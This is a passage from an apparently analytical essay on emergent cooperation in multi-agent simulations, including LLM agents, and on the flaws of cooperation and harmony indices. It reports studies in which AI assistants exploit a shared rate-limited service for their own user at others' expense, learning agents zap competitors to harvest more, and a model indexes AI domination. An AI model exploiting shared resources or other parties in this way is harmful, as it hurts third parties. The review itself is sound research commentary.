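### Whether deployment selects agents or teams

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, selection during deployment acts on individual agents, because users compare their own results with other people's and switch to whatever works better. In the paper's example, many AI assistants share access to an online service with a usage limit. An aggressive assistant gets more for its own user but slows the service for everyone. A model could therefore succeed commercially because it is good at exploiting others. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* similarly assumes that selection acts on individuals,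 since its agents go bankrupt one at a time.

Willis and his co-authors acknowledge that their model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and they present the results as indications of risk rather than precise predictions. They suggest that developers could use training or default prompts to bias their models towards collective welfare, much as they already build in safeguards against misuse. Such a bias would make an assistant less useful to its individual user. Users in the paper's simulations abandon less profitable assistants, so the only developer to add this bias would probably lose customers.

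*The Evolution of Cooperation in Business* (2012) used simulations to compare individual selection with group selection, which an organisation would apply if it judged whole teams. A defector that joins a group of cooperators gets the best individual score in the population, so individual selection reproduces it. Under group selection, the defector's group does worse than the others and disappears. Strategies that recognised defectors could limit the damage under individual selection, but a small percentage of defectors still got high scores by ending up in favourable groups. Group selection also produced the highest average scores.

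Teams can get some of the same effect by sharing rewards, without anyone copying or disbanding whole groups. In *Group-level selection avoids the tragedy of the commons* (2020), each agent keeps a fraction i of its own payoff, and the group divides the rest equally. At i = 1 selection is purely individual, and at i = 0 every member of a group has the same chance of reproducing. Applied to the public goods game above, where contributions double, this rule makes contributing worthwhile for an agent only when

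i < 1/(n − 1)

In a team of four, agents can keep up to a third of their own earnings and still benefit from contributing, but this limit falls to less than 1.6% in a team of 64.

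## Digital ecosystems in which no move is labelled cooperation

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided beforehand which moves were cooperative and what each was worth. In a digital ecosystem they decide neither, and there may be no stated reward at all. The agents have to find resources, stay alive and reproduce, and researchers have to identify any cooperation afterwards from records of how the agents moved, ate and died.

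In 2007, the biologists Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner defined cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection favours because of that benefit. Elephants benefit beetles by producing dung that the beetles eat, but selection did not favour producing dung for that reason, so it is not cooperation. In a digital ecosystem, an observer who sees one agent gain from another's behaviour still has to find out why the behaviour spread before calling it cooperation.

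### Programs that copy themselves over their partners

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) built an ecosystem of 16,384 programs in machine code for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. Each program, which they call a tape, is 32 bytes long and starts out random.

In every round, each program receives 24 units of energy and can store at most 255. The simulator pairs it with another program and joins the two into a loop of 64 bytes. Both run at once, each starting from its own half, and either can read or change any byte in the loop. Each instruction uses 1 unit of energy. A program's chance of executing the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so the program with more energy runs faster. At the end of the round, the simulator cuts the loop in half and returns the halves to the population as two programs.

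No instruction makes a program reproduce, so a program has to contain code that copies the program over its partner's half, destroying whatever was there. A person can write such a replicator in 11 bytes, but in these runs replicators arose from the random bytes without anyone designing them.

The only social instruction in the main experiments is STEAL. It takes energy from the partner, but the thief keeps only 80% and the rest is lost. Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it does not steal while replicating. They add that this does not make it harmless, since it still overwrites its partner. With a replicator that executes 11 instructions and a single theft of 16 units, a program's energy changes over a round as follows:

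| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Does not steal | 13 | −3 |
| Steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

A program that steals ends up with 12.8 more units of energy than one that doesn't, whether or not its partner steals, yet two thieves end up with less than two programs that leave each other's energy alone. This is a donation game in which a program that holds back gives up 12.8 units and saves its partner 16. By the rule from the first section, restraint can spread only if it raises the probability of meeting a restrained partner by more than 12.8/16, or 0.8. When pairing is random, restraint doesn't change that probability, so thieves would be expected to take over if energy were the same as fitness.

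Thieves did not take over. In well-mixed populations with mutation, stealing settled at low levels whether the researchers fixed the size of each theft or let the programs set it. To check that mutation was not just breaking the thieves' code, the researchers switched mutation off, then added working replicators and the STEAL instruction to random populations, each at a frequency of 1%. Thieves stayed below 20% both in well-mixed populations and on a grid where each program interacted only with its four neighbours.

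The grid had a larger effect on other evolved traits. Programs in local populations had more complex code and resembled one another more. When some locations received much more energy than others, well-mixed populations remained simple and short of energy, while local ones became richer and more complex. These results measure welfare and complexity, so they cannot by themselves show that neighbours treated one another better.

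### Why stealing stayed rare

One explanation is that thieves starve before they can reproduce. Suppose a program steals δ units with each of the 11 writes it needs to copy itself. Each write then costs the pair 1 + 0.2δ units. Without savings, the pair has 48 units between them, so the copy fails if

11 × (1 + 0.2δ) > 48

This happens once δ exceeds about 17. The prediction fits the runs without mutation, in which stealing fell sharply when the researchers raised the size of a theft from 16 to 32.

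The wasted-energy explanation does not fit Jha and colleagues' wider test, which varied both the size of a theft and the fraction that the thief keeps. The formula predicts starvation at five of the six theft sizes when thieves keep 25%, and at none when they keep 95%. Yet thieves made up 21% of the population in the first case and 20% in the second. The formula ignores saved energy, so it may exaggerate the danger of starving, but wasted energy cannot be the whole explanation. Jha and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest that the way programs replicate also matters.

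They explored this with a simpler model of 1,000 agents that either always cooperate or always defect. Agents meet at random and keep their energy between encounters. In each encounter, one agent, more likely the one with more energy, overwrites the other's strategy with its own. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each, two defectors lose 0.5 each, and a defector that meets a cooperator gains 3.5 while the cooperator loses 2.

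Changing only the order of events reversed the result. Defectors took over if the winner depended on energy after the interaction, while cooperators took over if it depended on energy before the interaction or if overwriting came first. When the agents also inherited their timing rule, cooperation took over unless mutual defection produced extra energy, in which case cooperators still kept a substantial share.

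The reversal occurs because overwriting changes an agent's strategy but leaves its energy in place, so the winner's strategy ends up controlling both agents' energy. If the winner is chosen before the interaction, its strategy gains 1.5 units in total from a mixed pair, whether the winner is the cooperator or the defector, so exploitation gives the defector's strategy no advantage. Two cooperators gain 4 units between them, while two defectors lose 1, so cooperators accumulate more energy and win more of the later encounters.

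### Cooperation or better competition

The machine-code programs inherit energy in the same way. If a program steals 16 units and then overwrites its partner, it gains 12.8 units but its new copy starts with 16 fewer, so together they have 3.2 fewer than if the original had not stolen. For a program that will overwrite its partner anyway, leaving the partner's energy alone is closer to providing for its offspring than to helping a stranger.

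The result that Jha and colleagues present as cooperation without memory or assortment resembles kin selection. Partners in the well-mixed runs did meet at random, but because of overwriting, the program that benefits from restraint is often a copy of the one that showed it.

Stealing can still help a program win the race to overwrite its partner, so programs that do not steal need some other advantage. Jha and colleagues argue that these programs build up savings over many rounds and therefore run faster in later encounters. In one encounter they publish in detail, the program that did not steal began with 200 units and the thief with 157. After the first theft, the non-thief erased the STEAL instruction the thief had just used. The thief stole once more and moved ahead, 179 units to 165. But when the thief returned to the start of its code, the altered bytes sent it to an instruction that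 stopped it, and the non-thief copied itself over the thief.

Those two programs only competed with each other, and the one labelled cooperative won. Any cooperation was between the winner and its copy, which inherited whatever energy remained. The label also describes how a program treated its partner's energy, while selection depended on whether it replaced that partner. Resetting the energy of every overwritten half to a fixed amount could separate the two. If programs still refrained from stealing, the benefit to their copies could not be the reason.

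Another experiment makes the low rate of stealing harder to interpret. The researchers added a SHARE instruction, which gives energy to the partner without loss, and stopped giving free energy to programs that held more than 128 units. A program could then share energy to get below the limit, collect the free energy and have its partner return what it had shared. Such sharing benefits both programs by drawing extra energy from the environment.

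In one version, the richer program always ran first, while in the other the simulator chose at random. With random choice, stealing was not significantly different from zero, so a low rate of stealing does not by itself show that energy-based selection removed the programs that stole. When the richer program ran first and each theft took 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population if the simulator deducted the energy for each instruction from the program that executed it. Sharing dominated if the simulator instead deducted it from the owner of the memory that the instruction accessed.

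The second accounting rule produced another ambiguous behaviour in runs without stealing, where some programs used their partner's energy to copy themselves. Jha and colleagues call such strategies "mutualistic" in one sentence and "synergistic exploitation" in the next, and an observer who saw only the copying could defend either description.

In some of their experiments, the researchers did set the payoffs, so they knew which answer was cooperative. Programs earned energy by solving arithmetic problems, either alone or jointly. Two solo solvers received 5 units each and two joint solvers received 6 each. When a solo solver was paired with a joint solver, the solo solver received 7 and its partner received 2. Programs mostly evolved to solve the joint problem, more often on the grid than in well-mixed populations. Joint solutions became much rarer when programs had to communicate their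 private inputs.

### An ecosystem without rewards

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) used much larger worlds and gave the agents no task. Their biggest world had more than a million grid cells and supported over 60,000 agents at a time. Each agent had its own small neural network, which had no memory and chose actions based on what the agent sensed at that moment.

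Agents need water, energy and biomass, which makes up their bodies. An agent that gathers enough can produce a child directly behind it. The child receives a fixed amount of the parent's resources and a copy of the parent's network with small random changes to the weights. Agents die of shortages, attacks or old age, and whatever they were carrying falls to the ground. Nobody scores the agents or picks which ones reproduce. In John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, project leader Aaron Walsman says that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation".

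In worlds with a beach, agents without a compass often wandered inland and died there. Their bodies gradually moved biomass from the water to the land, until too little remained in the water to feed the population. Agents with a compass evolved to travel inland, eat the accumulated biomass and return to the water, which the researchers call mining. The agents that died inland had not evolved to do so for the benefit of later generations, so the biomass they left was a by-product that happened to benefit others, like the elephant's dung.

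Bejjani and colleagues also had to define mining afterwards, and chose a drop of at least 10% in the free biomass on land from its previous peak. By that measure, agents with a compass evolved mining in all four runs in worlds at least 256 cells wide, in three of four at 128 cells and in two of four at 64.

Mining emerged more reliably in large worlds than in sets of smaller ones with the same combined area and starting population. It emerged in all four worlds that were 512 cells wide and in 15 of 16 that were 256 wide, but it was unreliable in the 64 worlds that were 128 wide, where many populations died out. In a separate analysis, the estimated extinction rate was about 25 times higher at width 128 than at 512. Larger populations produce more mutants and are less likely to be wiped out by an early accident.

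In another set of runs, agents in an ocean world could attack each other. Those with vision became better at finding food and at killing. At a width of 512, their population averaged about 16,300, compared with 7,300 for blind agents. They attacked in 1.5% of their actions, compared with 4.5% for blind agents, but killed about 0.75 agents per attack instead of 0.38. A cooperation index based on how often agents attack would therefore rate the sighted agents as more peaceful, although they were more skilled predators. When the researchers halved attack damage in a smaller ocean, attacks also became rarer and populations grew, because killing took more effort.

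Bejjani and colleagues report no cooperation, but they were not studying it and did not define a measure of it. The agents also had few ways to cooperate. They could not give food to one another, and without memory they could not repay a particular neighbour.

Cooperation between relatives remains possible, because children appear next to their parents. Each agent also inherits a colour, with small mutations, and sighted agents can see it. If agents attacked similar-coloured neighbours less often than others at the same distance, that would suggest they were sparing their relatives. To test whether this restraint evolved because it helped relatives, the researchers could compare runs in which children appear beside their parents with runs in which children appear at random.

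### Hunter-gatherers with assigned morals

In *Why Are We Moral?*, which appeared at a leading language-technology conference in 2026, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead told each agent how moral to be and then watched which kinds survived. The agents, built on GPT-5-mini, live in a simulated prehistoric society where they can gather plants, hunt, share food, send messages, rob, fight and reproduce.

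Each run starts with eight agents, two of each of four moral types. Universal agents care about everyone and never rob or fight. Reciprocal agents help those who are willing to help others. Kin-focused agents care only about their family and may harm anyone else. Selfish agents care about nobody, not even their own children. Children inherit their parent's type without mutation.

The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had at least one living member at step 80. Several types could survive in the same run.

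| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived least often, in four of the 20 runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation is the main driver of survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. But the selfish agents also abandoned their children, which start with 3 of a possible 40 health points and usually need food from a parent, so their lineages could have died out for that reason alone.

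The kin-focused type is a better test of selfishness towards strangers, because its members look after their children. It survived most often in the baseline setting and was the dominant type there in most runs with each of the three language models tested. Zhou and colleagues explain that kin-focused agents benefited from the help of universal agents while giving their own surplus to their families. This looks more like successful free riding than evidence that caring about a wider group helps agents survive.

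Kin-focused agents survived in six of the eight baseline runs but died out in all four runs with scarce resources, and in every run where agents had less time to communicate. If scarcity had no effect, all six survivals would fall in the baseline runs only about 3% of the time. The evidence for the other shifts is weaker. Universal agents survived in every run with hidden types and in half of the baseline runs, but if hiding types had no effect, they would still do at least this much better in the hidden-type runs about 14% of the time. Each type started with only two founders, so a few failed hunts could eliminate a lineage.

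Zhou and colleagues also argue that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others, because their own behaviour is easy to read. This fits the runs with hidden types but not the runs with less communication, which they also cite, because reciprocal agents survived in three of those runs and universal agents in only two.

The researchers wrote the moral types into the prompts, so the agents' kindness is not itself a result of evolution. GPT-5 correctly inferred an agent's type from its behaviour 89% of the time, which mainly shows that agents followed their instructions. The researchers acknowledge this and treat only the changes in population as emergent.

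The rest of the design also encouraged cooperation. It takes about four hunters to have a 90% chance of killing an animal in one round, and the one that strikes the last blow receives all the food. The instructions tell every agent, whatever its type, to keep notes on whether the killer shared fairly, who was a free rider and how to retaliate. They even suggest planning retaliation if the killer has not shared after three steps, so the agents did not have to evolve or discover the idea of reciprocity.

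Most importantly, the simulation could not produce a new kind of cheat. In three of the four settings, agents could see each other's true moral types, so a selfish agent could not pass as a universal one. Hiding the types in the fourth setting made deception possible, but without mutation, no universal agent could have a child that claimed to care about everyone and robbed its neighbours. The experiment therefore tests whether cooperative types can survive alongside three fixed competitors, but not whether they could survive cheats that evolved among their own descendants.

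## How cooperation and harmony indices are built

When no one has labelled moves as cooperative or uncooperative in advance, researchers have to decide afterwards what counts as cooperation. Even in a simple game, every cooperation index requires them to choose what to observe, how to put the observations on a common scale, how to combine them into one number, and how to average over agents, time and runs. Each of these steps discards information, so populations that behave very differently can get the same score.

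### Counting acts

Suppose four agents play twelve rounds of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and each agent meets every other agent four times. A and B always donate, C plays tit-for-tat with each partner separately, and D never donates.

| Agent | Strategy | Donations made | Donations received | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always donates | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| B | Always donates | 12 | 8 | 12 |
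| C | Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 15 |
| D | Never donates | 0 | 9 | 27 |

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, which here is 33 donations out of 48 opportunities, or 69%. It doesn't show who made the donations. If all four agents had donated about two-thirds of the time, the rate would be about the same, but the population would have no free rider.

Researchers also count cooperation differently. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) trained agents by trial and error in several social dilemmas. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they define the cooperation rate as the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. By that definition, the four agents above score 50%, because both sides donated in 12 of their 24 encounters.

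In the Coin Game, taking a coin of another player's colour hurts that player. Altmann and colleagues measured the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour. Agents that took every coin they could reach would score about 50% with two players and 25% with four. The same percentage therefore represents more restraint in the four-player game, unless the score is rescaled so that indiscriminate collecting counts as zero.

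### Putting payoffs on a scale

Total payoff depends on the units of the game and on how long it lasts. To compare games, researchers can place it between two reference points:

scaled welfare = (W − W_D) / (W_max − W_D)

Here W is the population's total payoff, W_D is the total if everyone defects, and W_max is the highest attainable total. The four agents earn 66 in total. They would earn 0 if they all defected and 96 if they all cooperated, so their scaled welfare is 69%.

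In the donation game, every donation adds b − c = 2 to the total payoff, so total payoff and the cooperation rate both measure how many donations were made. An index that averaged them would count the same thing twice while appearing to combine two kinds of evidence.

The choice of reference points can change a score greatly. In the collective-risk game described earlier, a group of 64 in which everybody contributes scores 75% on Willis and colleagues' scale, which runs from the worst possible average payoff to the best. With the formula above, it scores 67%, because that scale starts at what the group earns when nobody contributes. On *CoopEval*'s scale, where universal cooperation is 100%, it would score 100%. Scaling also requires knowing the best attainable outcome, which is easy in a small game but usually impossible in an open-ended ecosystem.

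### Equality of payoffs and of work

A total does not show how agents share it. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, measured equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

N is the number of agents and Rᵢ is the total payoff of agent i. The double sum adds the payoff differences between all agents, counting each pair twice. In the example this sum is 96, so E = 1 − 96/(2 × 4 × 66) = 0.82.

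E does not depend on which agent earns the most. If D and A swapped payoffs, an unconditional cooperator would earn the most, but E would still be 0.82. Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change E, but adding the same amount to every payoff raises it. Altmann and colleagues altered the rewards during training but calculated E from the original rewards, so the alterations could not change E by themselves.

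When one agent takes all the rewards, the formula above gives 1/N, which is 0.25 for four agents. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which also uses an equality measure based on the Gini coefficient, however, describes this case as a score of 0. If everybody defects and earns nothing, E is 0/0, which is undefined.

The same paper measures how evenly agents share the work of producing a public good. Its labour measure is 0 when one agent does everything and 1 when all do the same amount. The equality formula gives 0.70 for the donations in the table and 0.82 for the payoffs, so D's free riding shows up more clearly in the donations.

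### Sustainability, peace and survival

Perolat and colleagues studied twelve agents that collected apples on a shared map. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped bare. An agent can also fire a beam that puts another agent in a time-out for 25 steps. The agents learned by trial and error, without copying or selection. Two of the study's measures were

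S = (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ

P = (NT − total steps spent in time-outs) / T

S is sustainability, and tᵢ is the average step at which agent i received a reward. P is peace, the average over T steps of the number of agents not in a time-out. In 2026, Altmann and colleagues still used the sustainability and peace measures, along with the equality formula.

In the four-agent example, suppose the pairings rotate from A–B and C–D to A–C and B–D and then to A–D and B–C. Counting only rounds in which an agent had a net gain, S is 6.46, close to the 6.5 for a steady income over twelve rounds. If the agents earned something in each of the first four rounds and then had no resource left, S would be 2.5. S does not account for the size of the rewards, so an agent that earns 100 in round 1 and 1 in round 12 also has a tᵢ of 6.5.

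Peace (P) is 4 in the example because the game has no time-outs. If one agent had spent three of the twelve rounds in a time-out, P would have been 3.75.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Early in training, Perolat and colleagues' agents learned not to use the beam, and peace rose. They also became so good at harvesting that they destroyed the stock of apples, and at the worst point collected less than half as many as when they moved at random. They then learned to remove competitors with the beam. Peace fell steadily, while sustainability and total rewards recovered and slightly exceeded their original levels, because fewer agents were harvesting at any moment. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. An average of peace and sustainability could have hidden the shift from overharvesting to using the beam, because the fall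 in peace could have offset the rise in sustainability.

Measures with the same name can be calculated differently. Cuervo and Alzate (2020), in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, used a similar apple game but calculated sustainability by adding up the apples left on the map at every step. Agents that never harvest score very well on this measure, but they have no reward times to average in the 2017 formula. Cuervo and Alzate also divided peace by the number of agents, which puts it between 0 and 1.

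Survival time applies where agents can die or go bankrupt. If dᵢ is the last round in which agent i is alive, the average is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ min(dᵢ, T)

If one of the four agents died after round 6, L would be 10.5 rounds, or 88% of the maximum. In Gupta and colleagues' fishing experiment, a run ended as soon as one agent starved, so the same death would give a survival time of 6 rounds, or 50%. Neither measure covers what would have happened after round 12, so a population about to collapse in round 13 gets the same full score as one that could continue indefinitely.

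### A strategy's long-run share

None of these measures takes selection into account. The long-run share of a strategy is the share of the population that it approaches if selection continues:

x∞ = lim x(t) as t → ∞

If mutation or chance keeps the shares changing, researchers can use the average share over a long period or over many runs.

Suppose the four agents represent a large population that is half unconditional cooperators, a quarter tit-for-tat players and a quarter defectors, and that each match lasts four rounds. Under the replicator dynamics, defectors first grow from 25% to about 47% of the population by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. As unconditional cooperators become rare, defectors mostly meet tit-for-tat players and one another, and they die out. The final population is about 88% tit-for-tat players and 12% unconditional cooperators. D earns the most in the table,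 but its strategy has a long-run share of zero. If the tit-for-tat players had been unconditional cooperators instead, the defectors' long-run share would have been 100%.

This measure comes closest to showing whether a population can sustain cooperation, but it leaves out how long the process takes and how much welfare the population loses during it. It also depends on the selection rule and the population's starting mix, so researchers cannot determine it from a single recording of behaviour.

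### Correlation multiplied by performance

Cuervo and Alzate tried to capture cooperation in one formula:

ψ = ρ × J

J is the performance of the whole system, and ρ measures how strongly the agents' actions correlate. The index defines cooperation as coordination that improves performance, so agents that act independently score zero even if they all do well. This sensibly avoids counting success as cooperation when it comes only from plentiful resources.

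In the apple game, J is the average payoff and ρ is mutual information divided by entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable an agent's actions are, and mutual information measures how much of that unpredictability disappears once an observer knows what nearby agents are doing.

They trained ten agents either to maximise their own rewards or to maximise rewards and mutual information together, with 30 runs of each. The final index averaged 14.5 with the extra objective and 3.0 without it. Average payoff was 39% higher, at 293 apples compared with 212, so most of the nearly fivefold difference came from the correlation term. The increase in that term is unsurprising, because the agents were trained to maximise it. The higher scores for equality (0.95 compared with 0.75) and peace (0.82 compared with 0.51) are better evidence that the agents treated one another differently.

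The index cannot detect universal, constant cooperation. An agent that always donates is perfectly predictable, so its entropy and mutual information are both zero. If every agent behaves this way, the general formula gives ψ = 0 and the version for the apple game contains 0/0, even though the donation game has no better outcome. Agents that always defect have the same zero correlation. The experiment avoided dividing by zero because its training method encouraged some randomness, but as behaviour becomes more constant, the index depends on the ratio of two ever smaller numbers.

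A shared external cue can have the opposite effect. Suppose all agents see a light that turns green in a random half of the rounds, and they donate only when it is green. Any agent's action then predicts every other agent's, so ρ = 1. They average 1 unit per encounter, half of what constant cooperators earn, and ψ = 1. This population scores higher than the constant cooperators even though no agent responds to another.

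If researchers know about the light, they can calculate mutual information separately for green and red rounds, and it falls to zero. But they may not know about every cue. In the apple game, two agents can head for the same trees only because both can see them.

Mutual information also depends on how researchers group the data. In the four-agent example, at least one agent in every pair does the same thing each time they meet, so mutual information is zero for all six pairs. If researchers pool C's encounters with its three partners, knowing what the partner did removes two-thirds of the uncertainty about what C did. Only the pooled calculation shows that C treats cooperators and defectors differently.

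### Adding and multiplying

Most composite indices combine several measures by adding or multiplying them. The additive version is a weighted average, w₁m₁ + w₂m₂, where the weights sum to 1. The multiplicative version is a weighted geometric mean, m₁^w₁ × m₂^w₂. If welfare is 0.9, peace is 0.1 and the weights are equal, the average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3. Taking the lower of the two measures would give 0.1.

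Economists have a formula that covers all three cases:

((m₁^r + m₂^r)/2)^(1/r)

The power mean of several measures, with exponent r, is their ordinary average when r = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0 and the minimum as r becomes very negative, so r determines how much a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. *GTAlign* (2025) combines the welfare of a user, U, with that of the language model assisting the user, L, using the geometric mean √(UL), which is zero if either U or L is zero.

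The same property can be a disadvantage, because when peace is zero, a multiplicative index is zero whether the population is starving or prosperous. An additive index still distinguishes these cases, but it can give a high score to a population that is constantly violent if its output is high.

The weights in an index determine how large a gain in one measure offsets a loss in another. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a gain of 10 points in the first measure offsets a loss of 15 in the second. A measure's effect on the ranking of populations also depends on how much it varies between them, so a measure that is nearly the same in every population cannot change the ranking much. Weights can also fail to reflect the makeup of a population, as when the Index of Differential Capabilities gives equal weight to opponents that are not equally common.

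*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) documents its composite better than most. Its Stability Score is

max(0, αP + βV − γC)

where P and V count in a society's favour, C counts against it, and α, β and γ are weights. The paper explains why total resources would not be enough. A total does not penalise a society in which one agent does all the work, ignores the elimination of agents, and does not distinguish cooperation from coercion.

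It also proves that if one society has a higher score and does no worse on P, V or C, then it is better on at least one of them. An index is hardly necessary in such cases. When one society is better on P and the other on C, the weights determine which ranks higher. The proof also covers only the three measures, so individual agents could still be worse off in the higher-scoring society. Because the score cannot fall below zero, a society just bad enough to reach zero gets the same score as a far worse one.

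*Emergence World* (2026), a platform for long-running simulations of agent societies, reports some of its measures side by side instead of combining them into one index. For example, it reports the Gini coefficient alongside "velocity", the average number of compute credits an agent voluntarily transfers to other agents each day. A society can be equal because its members share or because they never trade, and readers can tell which only if the two figures are separate.

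### Coexistence and harmony

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, applies an additive composite to people and AI systems together:

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

The terms stand for safety, mutual utility, reversibility, the AI systems' freedom to develop, and conflict. The mathematical model assumes that society always moves in the direction that raises J fastest, so J cannot fall. Its rise in the model is therefore not evidence that societies tend toward coexistence.

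Chakraborty reports a separate "coexistence index" from simulations. The paper describes it as showing whether human viability, AI development and governance are all high while conflict stays under control, but gives no formula for combining these factors. The index is 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much.

The two low scores describe very different situations. A separate index of AI domination is 0.452 without governance and zero with too much governance, where conflict is also lower. In another set of simulations, the starting conditions that led to AI domination had an average coexistence index of 0.513, which is higher than the score for the over-governed society, where no domination occurs. Chakraborty presents the simulations as illustrations of the theory, and their variables are not measured from real societies.

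"Harmony index" does not name any standard measure. Two self-published examples use the word for almost unrelated things.

*Week 6 — Measuring Harmony*, a July 2025 post on a personal project blog, describes simulated contributors to open-source software. Its index is

0.6 × average task success + 0.4 × fairness

where fairness is 1/(1 + variance of the agents' task loads). The post reports an average of 0.809 for 15 agents over ten steps and concludes that they performed well and shared responsibility effectively. The same score could come from 68% success with perfectly even loads, or from perfect success with a fairness of only 0.52.

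The fairness term also depends on how many tasks there are. Loads of 9, 10, 10 and 11 have a variance of 0.5 and a fairness of 0.67. If every agent does ten times as much, the proportions stay the same, but the variance rises to 50 and fairness drops to 0.02. One minus the Gini coefficient would be the same in both cases.

The choice of labour-equality measure can affect the index more than the agents' behaviour does. Treating the donations in the four-agent example as task loads, and the cooperation rate as the success rate, gives an index of 0.43. Using the Gini-based measure instead would give 0.69.

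The other example, Varyon's *The Sherman Act for the Autonomous Age* (2026), appeared on a company website. Its "Harmony" index measures competition in markets where AI agents buy and sell. It averages five scores out of 100, for market concentration, changes in market share, signs of collusion, innovation and the survival of new firms. If sellers learn to keep prices high together, Harmony falls, but an index based on the sellers' payoffs would rise because they have cooperated successfully.

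Varyon uses an ordinary average, arguing that innovation can partly make up for a concentrated market. A market with scores of 30, 85, 90, 95 and 80 gets 76. The page correctly puts the geometric mean at about 70. It gives 60 for the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, but the correct figure is 63. If the lowest score fell from 30 to zero, the ordinary average would still be 70, while the geometric mean would be zero.

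### Averaging over agents, time and runs

An average over agents depends on which agents it includes. *Emergence World* calculates the Gini coefficient only for survivors, and warns that with at most ten agents, a change in one agent's wealth can shift the coefficient substantially. An agent's death can also shift it substantially. If four agents hold 2, 10, 10 and 10 units, E is 0.81, and if the poorest then dies, E for the survivors rises to 1.

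Averaging over time removes the order of events. In a 100-round run, a population that always cooperates for the first 50 rounds and never does so again has a cooperation rate of 50%, the same as one that alternates between cooperating and defecting throughout. Cooperation has collapsed in the first population, while the second may be stable. Reporting the cooperation rate for the last part of the run separately would distinguish them.

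One extreme run can dominate an average over runs, as happened with final resources in the donor game. The result also depends on whether E is calculated before or after the runs are combined. Suppose four agents play four runs, and a different agent takes everything each time. Calculating E for each run and then averaging measures equality within runs and gives 0.25, the lowest possible value for four agents. Adding up each agent's payoffs first measures equality over all four runs and gives E = 1, because every agent has won once.

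## High scores produced by the formula or the environment

A population can score well on a cooperation index even if none of its members could resist a defector. Either the formula or the environment can produce the high score, and in both cases agents with quite different strategies would have scored about as well.

### Agents that never meet

Suppose an index scores two populations by combining efficiency, equality, peace and sustainability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first population consists of reciprocators that trade, share a resource and sometimes quarrel. In the second, every agent lives on its own patch and never meets another agent.

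| | Efficiency | Equality | Peace | Sustainability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocators | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| Isolated agents | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.825 | 0.740 |

The isolated agents achieve less than half the reciprocators' efficiency. They get perfect scores on the other three measures because they are all equally poor, have nobody to fight, and take too little to exhaust their patches. As a result, they rank first by the arithmetic mean. If the other three measures have equal weights, efficiency must have more than 37% of the total weight for the reciprocators to rank above the isolated agents.

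The reciprocators have the highest geometric mean, but only narrowly. The isolated agents would lead again if their efficiency were 0.32 instead of 0.30, or if the index had a fifth measure, such as the absence of theft, on which they scored 1 and the reciprocators 0.8 (the geometric means would then be 0.786 for the isolated agents and 0.758 for the reciprocators). Adding more measures of harm avoidance makes the problem worse, since a population can score perfectly on them just because its members avoid one another.

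The isolated agents never have a chance to defect, so they could all be unconditional defectors and the four scores would be the same. A useful check is to run the same agents without contact and report how much contact changes each measure. If the reciprocators would score the same as the isolated agents when living apart, contact raises their efficiency by 0.4 but lowers equality and peace by 0.2 each and sustainability by 0.3, so cooperation could explain only the gain in efficiency.

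### When cooperating is the selfish choice

Game theorists write R for what each of two cooperators earns and P for what each of two defectors earns. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. According to *Fairness over Equality* (2026), agents in a social dilemma must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (R > P) and to cooperating with a defector (R > S). They must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

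The donation game has both, because its payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. As *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) explains, in a snowdrift game defecting pays when the partner cooperates, and in a stag hunt it pays when the partner defects. In a harmony game it never pays:

R > T and S > P

Cooperating may be an agent's best selfish choice because the agent benefits from its own act. Suppose an agent loses 1 by clearing a path, which gives its partner 3 and itself 1.5. The payoffs are then R = 3.5, T = 3, S = 0.5 and P = 0, so selection favours clearing the path. The agent would clear it even if it lived alone, and the partner's gain is only a by-product.

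Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, shows that pairwise interactions with additive effects always produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a harmony game. If cooperating takes c from an agent's payoff and returns d to it, whatever the partner does, then the agent gains c − d by defecting, both against a cooperator (T − R) and against a defector (P − S). Defection therefore gives the higher payoff against both kinds of partner or against neither.

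Abundance can have the same effect. Suppose an agent can spend its turn gathering g units of food or robbing its partner of 3:

| | Partner gathers | Partner robs |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | g | g − 3 |
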